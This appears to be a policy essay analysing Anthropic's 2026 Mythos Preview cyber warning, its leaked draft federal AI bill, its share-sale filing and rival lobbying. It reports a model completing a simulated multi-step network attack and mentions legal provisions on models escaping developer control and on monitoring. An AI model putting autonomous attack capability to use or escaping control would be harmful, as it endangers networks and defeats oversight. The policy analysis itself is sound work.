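Outside testing can reduce this problem, and Britain's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it estimated would take a person 20 hours. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the institute could not say whether Mythos Preview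 would succeed against a well-protected one.

### Marketing or protection?

The announcement clearly promoted Anthropic's technology. On the same day, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026) advertised the model as "a fundamentally new model class". Glasswing's partners needed a way to use the model, so a listing alone is weak evidence of promotion, but the benchmark scores in coding and reasoning did not help defenders. The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move". He denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust data it would not release.

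The British test doesn't fully address Schneier's argument, because it measured attacks more than the search for new flaws. Mozilla's experience is more relevant. The first update on Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), from 22 May, says that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Mozilla may also have searched harder the second time.

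The same update includes evidence that Anthropic's early figures overstated the danger. Security firms, and in a few cases Anthropic itself, checked 1,752 open-source flaws that Mythos Preview had rated high or critical. They found that 90.6% were real, but only 62.4% deserved one of those ratings. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found a similar gap after nearly five months. Where both ratings were available, Claude had rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, but drew these figures from Anthropic's ledger.

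By then Anthropic counted 26,153 findings. Its ledger listed only 202 as fixed, although its dashboard showed 421. The flaws could be real even though few were fixed. Anthropic says people can't check and repair them as fast as the model finds them, and some volunteer maintainers asked the company to slow down. The ledger also seems to leave out most of the flaws partners found in their own software, where repairs are probably quicker.

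The slow repairs affect whether the warning reduced risk, because a warning only helps once someone acts on it. In Ding's example, public warnings would raise the chance of an accident if defenders cut the risk by 2 percentage points per warning instead of 3 and the return to the lab stayed at 4.

The strongest evidence that Anthropic believed its warning is that it gave the model to about 50 organisations, many with expert security teams that would have noticed if the model were ordinary. Anthropic also presumably lost revenue by not selling the model widely, but its financial sacrifice is less convincing evidence because $100 million of free usage costs less than that to provide and introduced the product to large customers that might later pay for it. Simon Willison (2026), who has no part in the project, wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing* that the restriction sounded necessary.

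Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power for a wider release. When it proposed to add about 70 companies in April, White House officials objected partly because they thought it had less capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits*. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that "compute is not a constraint", as quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Outsiders can't check this, and if there was a shortage, Anthropic would have given up much less by being cautious.

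The restriction did not last long. On 2 June Anthropic wrote that, to its knowledge, no developer had yet built safeguards strong enough to release such a model generally. By 12 June it had released Fable 5, with safeguards it described as substantially more effective than those of any earlier model. Anthropic may have finished work it had promised in April, but ten days is a short time for such a large change in its public statements.

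Anthropic's warning could serve as both protection and marketing, and there is evidence for both. Independent tests and Mozilla's repairs suggest that the danger was real, while the ratings suggest that Anthropic's first figures overstated it. Anthropic's approach to access has since moved closer to OpenAI's. In October 2026, Anthropic announced three levels of access that security professionals can apply for, and said that Glasswing's members would move into one of them.

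## Anthropic's draft federal bill and its stock-market filing

In October 2026, outsiders got an unusually clear view of what Anthropic wants from lawmakers. Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that the company had been showing to congressional offices. Ten days later, Anthropic filed the registration statement for its public share sale, in which it had to tell investors how its support for regulation might hurt them.

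Both documents help to test the common accusation that Anthropic practises regulatory capture, steering regulation to serve the company it is supposed to restrain. The White House AI adviser David Sacks made the accusation in October 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's record later that month in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that the company tries "to make safety something on which AI companies compete".

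### Anthropic's earlier positions

SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the state act against a developer before its model had harmed anyone. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) describes Anthropic as an opponent of that bill and a supporter of the far weaker SB 53. This is roughly right for July 2024, when Anthropic asked for major changes to SB 1047, including an end to enforcement before harm. After legislators made some of the changes, Amodei told Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, though he was not certain. OpenAI and Meta opposed the bill.

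Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025. It may have done so because it preferred a law that required little of it, or because the bill could pass. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strongest state AI bills had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had become law. A company that wanted some law rather than none therefore had a reason to support a modest one.

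In June 2025 Congress was considering a ten-year freeze on state AI laws. Semafor's *The CEO of AI company Anthropic warns against deregulation* reports that Amodei called the freeze "far too blunt" and asked for a national rule requiring leading companies to disclose their safety policies. Anthropic already published such policies, so it would have had to change little to comply. A year later, in Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026), he argues that transparency laws are not enough and that models should face testing and auditing, as cars and drugs do. He also says governments should be able to block or reverse the release of a model that falls short.

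A proposal in the Massachusetts Senate would make large developers hire independent evaluators to assess catastrophic risks every four months, three times as often as the audits in Illinois. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* reports that Anthropic disagrees with its competitors about the proposal. Anthropic's position fits the theory of raising rivals' costs better than anything else in its record, because it already works closely with outside evaluators. But its advantage over OpenAI would be small, because OpenAI signed agreements with evaluators only a month after Anthropic announced its own.

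### What the draft bill would do

An Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the draft and said it represented the company's Advanced AI Framework, a set of proposals from June. "These are sensible policies we believe Congress should act on," the spokesperson said, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

The framework would apply to companies that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. In *一份秘密草案背后，AI巨头的野心藏不住了*, an article for the Chinese outlet Huxiu, Chen Yuli (2026) counts five such companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

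Under the draft, these companies would write safety frameworks, publish transparency reports, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents to the Commerce Department within 15 days. Independent evaluators would examine the companies periodically and would have 72 hours to tell Commerce about any imminent danger. A company could pay its own evaluator, as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

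To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to convince a federal court that there was a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency could suspend a model on its own, as Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

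The figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the risks that a company must plan for. The draft instead uses them to limit when the government can intervene. Chen points out that no publicly known AI incident has caused this much harm. The draft's test concerns the risk of harm, so a near miss could qualify, but Commerce would have to persuade a judge that a disaster was close.

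Finally, the draft would have preempted state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, including much of SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier.

### Comparison with the FRONTIER Act

The main bill already before Congress was the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July. LawAI, a legal research group, called the discussion draft behind it the best federal attempt so far, but thought its federal powers were too weak and that it overrode too much state law. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, finds Anthropic's draft bill even weaker in most respects.

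| Clause | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act, July version | Would it cost Anthropic less than its main rivals? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | Certify themselves and register with Commerce | Must meet standards and hold a licence | Slightly, because it already hosts evaluators |
| Blocking a model | Only by court order, with no deference to Commerce or the evaluators | Easier for the government | Anthropic may gain most from the restriction |
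| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden in a similar way | No, all large developers would benefit |
| State power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Removed | Kept | No, and OpenAI might benefit more |
| Security, escaped models and automated AI research | Better provisions | Weaker provisions | Unclear |

The clause on evaluators is evidence against the idea that Anthropic wrote the bill to hurt its main competitors. Charlie Bullock of LawAI expects self-certified auditors to compete by offering "the least bothersome audits available". A company that wanted to profit from its head start would ask for a difficult audit that it could pass and its competitors would fail. Under the draft, a careless developer could buy a lenient audit, so Anthropic would gain little from passing a demanding one.

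Chen argues that the established companies could adapt to the rules at the lowest cost, while later entrants would have to pay a great deal to enter the market. Suppose evaluation and reporting cost $10 million a year. That is 2% of revenue for a company earning $500 million but 0.05% for one earning $20 billion. The thresholds exempt small companies, which Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle "The Adolescence of Technology" Like Adults*, notes Amodei is concerned to protect. The burden would therefore fall on the next large challenger, and all five established companies would benefit.

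The limits on blocking a model probably matter most to Anthropic, because in June the government had forced only Anthropic to switch off its newest models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about enforcement against itself than about the government being unable to enforce rules against everyone. But Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the draft would leave export controls and other national security powers in place. The June directive barred foreign nationals from using the models, which resembles an export control, so the draft might not have prevented it.

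Limiting state courts could have helped OpenAI more. California's November 2026 lawsuit asks for an injunction against the company, though it is unclear whether the clause would have covered that case.

Most of these clauses would protect every large developer from government discretion, so they are better evidence that Anthropic wanted to shape the law in its own interest than that it wanted to raise rivals' costs.

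Anthropic circulated the draft before the November elections, in which Democrats won control of both houses of Congress from January 2027. In 2001, Philip Morris had argued for seeking a law while Republicans could still write a mild one. Anthropic may have reasoned the same way, or it may just have been trying to get a bill through the sitting Congress. Cimino said that some members had deep reservations about passing any AI law that did not also limit regulation.

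### Stricter bills in December

By early December, three stronger proposals were pending in Congress. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), all three would set up evaluations, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

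The MONITOR Act would pose a greater risk to Anthropic than to its competitors if officials who distrust the company controlled the approvals. The evaluators required by the SAFE AI Act would disrupt Anthropic less, because it has already given METR's staff broad access.

A limit on how fast capabilities grow could help or hurt the leading company. If every company had to improve at the same slow rate, the leader would keep its lead, much as limits on advertising protected Marlboro. If the limit applied only to the most capable models, it would hold back the leader while others caught up.

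### The critics and Anthropic's replies

Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Under the draft, a court would consider the harm that an order restricting a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the possible harm to the public if the model stayed available. Calvin thought it would probably be harder to get a court to restrict a dangerous model under the draft than under existing law. Hashim added that Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model, so only Congress could strengthen the rules. He warned that passing such a bill could forestall better regulation.

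Cimino replied that the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted. He promised to narrow the preemption clause and to give states a clearer role in setting standards for evaluators and in regulating a company's ability to shut down a model. He also accepted that it was probably time to reconsider the harm thresholds. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his statement at length in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

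He conceded less on blocking models. He argued that the power to stop a model is substantial and that courts should guard against its abuse, but that the standard must not be so high that nobody ever uses it. He compared it to the emergency powers for dangerous workplaces and chemicals. Mowshowitz objected that a mistake with frontier AI could be irreversible, so the government should be able to stop a model first and argue about it afterwards. Mowshowitz agreed that officials could abuse such a power, and described the June action against Anthropic's Fable 5 as terribly improvised. He proposed a formal procedure that a company could quickly challenge in court.

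In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Mowshowitz judged the draft stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others. He did not think it was clearly better than no law, because it would have overridden so much state law.

On 30 November, six weeks after the leak, Amodei published his own proposals. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) lists five elements that he wants in a law: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI systems that improve their successors, and a slower pace of development at the frontier. He also wrote that a federal law should "primarily be a floor rather than a ceiling", which would leave states free to go further in most areas, and that obeying it should not shield companies from liability. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) quotes both passages.

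In December Amodei explained the draft by saying that some congressional offices had asked for legislative language and that his team had gone beyond its intended task. He acknowledged mistakes and said he had not read the text, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text*. His account is hard to reconcile with the spokesperson's October statement that Congress should act on these policies, though a chief executive may well not read every draft. It also leaves unclear which terms Anthropic would have accepted if nobody had leaked the draft.

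The new proposals also drew criticism. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, complained in the conservative National Review that Amodei was again asking the government to impose his own rules on every frontier company. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thought the proposals did not go far enough, and wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement. If Anthropic designed its proposals mainly to please the safety movement, it had little success.

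### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains on its opening pages that the SEC does not vouch for the contents. But investors can sue if the document contains a false statement or omits a fact that matters to them, and the company can be liable even for an innocent mistake.

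Lawyers therefore write the section on risk factors defensively. Listing a risk does a company little harm, and if something goes wrong, the company can show that it warned investors. This makes the most quoted part of Anthropic's filing less remarkable. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". In the full passage, which is more guarded, Anthropic wrote that people inside and outside the company had raised concerns that advanced AI could pose such risks without adequate safeguards.

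In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), Mowshowitz thought the filing played down both the danger and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A company selling shares has some reason to do this, because it wants to look like a sound investment and to protect itself from lawsuits.

Securities law also affects what a company says outside the filing. When Anthropic submitted a confidential draft in June, its announcement gave no price or number of shares and stated that it was not an offer to sell. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, had resigned with a warning about extinction, and in September Amodei publicly agreed with much of what Coxon had said. Lansing argues that Amodei could hardly have denied the danger when a draft acknowledging it was already with the SEC. This makes Amodei's agreement with Coxon slightly weaker evidence of candour.

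Two of the risk factors bear directly on the capture theory. In one, Anthropic warned that regulators "have and could continue to use our disclosures" to justify closer scrutiny or stricter requirements than those for "less transparent competitors". Although "could" is ordinary legal caution, "have" means that regulators had already done this, and investors could sue if that were false. The risk resembles Verrecchia's proprietary cost, except that it comes from regulators instead of competitors, and it gives companies another reason to withhold bad news.

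In its stock-market filing, Anthropic warned that the rules it supports could "slow our growth relative to competitors". This does not refute the theory that it expects to gain from regulation, because risk factors list what might go wrong. A company that thought a law would probably help it would still include the chance that it might not.

Mowshowitz also found that Anthropic told investors it would accept embedded evaluators on its own, but would slow its research only if the whole industry did. Anthropic also said it would lose to its rivals if it failed to automate AI research, the activity that Amodei wants a law to slow down. The two positions are consistent if every company feels forced to race, as in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues. Sam Altman disliked Anthropic's condition and, Chen reports, told a conference in September that it was dangerous for companies to act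 responsibly only if their rivals did.

A month after the filing, Anthropic went slightly further, promising to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve the next one and to delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Amodei wants the legal waiting period to be 60 to 90 days. The 14-day wait is weak evidence that Anthropic could withstand the longer one, because even a company that would be ruined by a 60-day wait could manage 14. The six-week delay is more convincing because it is a greater sacrifice.

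Anthropic's shares rose about 8% to $98.85 in early trading on the day of the announcement, compared with an offering price of $83. Investors evidently did not expect the promises to seriously damage the company. They may also have hoped for a law that would slow competitors, but one morning's trading cannot show why they bought.

### Does the safety position pay?

The best argument that safety practices help Anthropic compete is that they attract staff. Amodei writes that many of the thousands of people Anthropic has recruited joined because of some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If he is right, these practices attract staff, but competitors soon copy them. Mowshowitz suspects that some candidates cite safety practices because they think it will help them fit in at Anthropic,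 which would make the effect look larger than it is.

The evidence on customers is weaker. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) put Anthropic ahead of OpenAI and xAI in June, and credited this largely to its early focus on business customers. Those customers may have chosen Anthropic because they value caution, but they may equally have chosen it because its coding tool is good.

Anthropic has gained influence. Congressional offices asked it for legislative text, and Altman copied its promise on evaluators within hours. *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026) records that Elon Musk also endorsed the September essay. Two days later, though, President Trump called the essay's premise a "sick conspiracy". In October, the Republican senator Bernie Moreno wrote a letter accusing Amodei of alarmism ahead of the share sale (Stan, 2026, *‘Panic-inducing’: Bernie Moreno takes on Anthropic’s Dario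 Amodei*).

Anthropic's most serious setback has come from the Pentagon. The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

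The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But in August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under another law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026). The dispute began over limits on military use rather than support for AI regulation, but the California ruling suggests that a company can face government retaliation for speaking publicly about such limits.

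So far Anthropic has been able to afford these costs. Mowshowitz calculates from the filing that it had $131 billion on hand and a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of 2026. Its founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, so outside investors cannot easily force it to abandon an expensive commitment. Amodei says the company has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Without an estimate of what it would have earned otherwise, nobody can tell whether its safety position has gained or lost it money overall.

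### What competitors spent and sought

Anthropic's competitors and their backers have also tried to shape the rules. Leading the Future, a network of political committees, reported raising $125 million in 2025. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The network wants a single national framework instead of separate state laws, and campaigns against candidates who favour strict state laws. Meta has put tens of millions of dollars into its own groups, which support sympathetic state politicians. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

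The opposition's spending suggests that some of the industry expects state laws to be expensive. It does not show that these laws would hurt Anthropic's rivals more than Anthropic, because investors in AI start-ups have their own reasons to dislike regulation.

In June 2026, OpenAI published a federal framework that called for severe-risk evaluations, comparable transparency reports and a stronger Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government body that tests frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that much of the press coverage discussed why OpenAI had written the framework. The paper's own criticism is that the proposals looked like a list of obligations, but many of them depended on others that the government would have to put in place first.

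By October, Anthropic and its opponents were closer on whether federal rules should replace state laws. Leading the Future wanted them to, and Anthropic's draft bill would have replaced several state laws. In his November essay, Amodei moved the company away from that position again, shortly before a Congress less friendly to preemption was due to take office.
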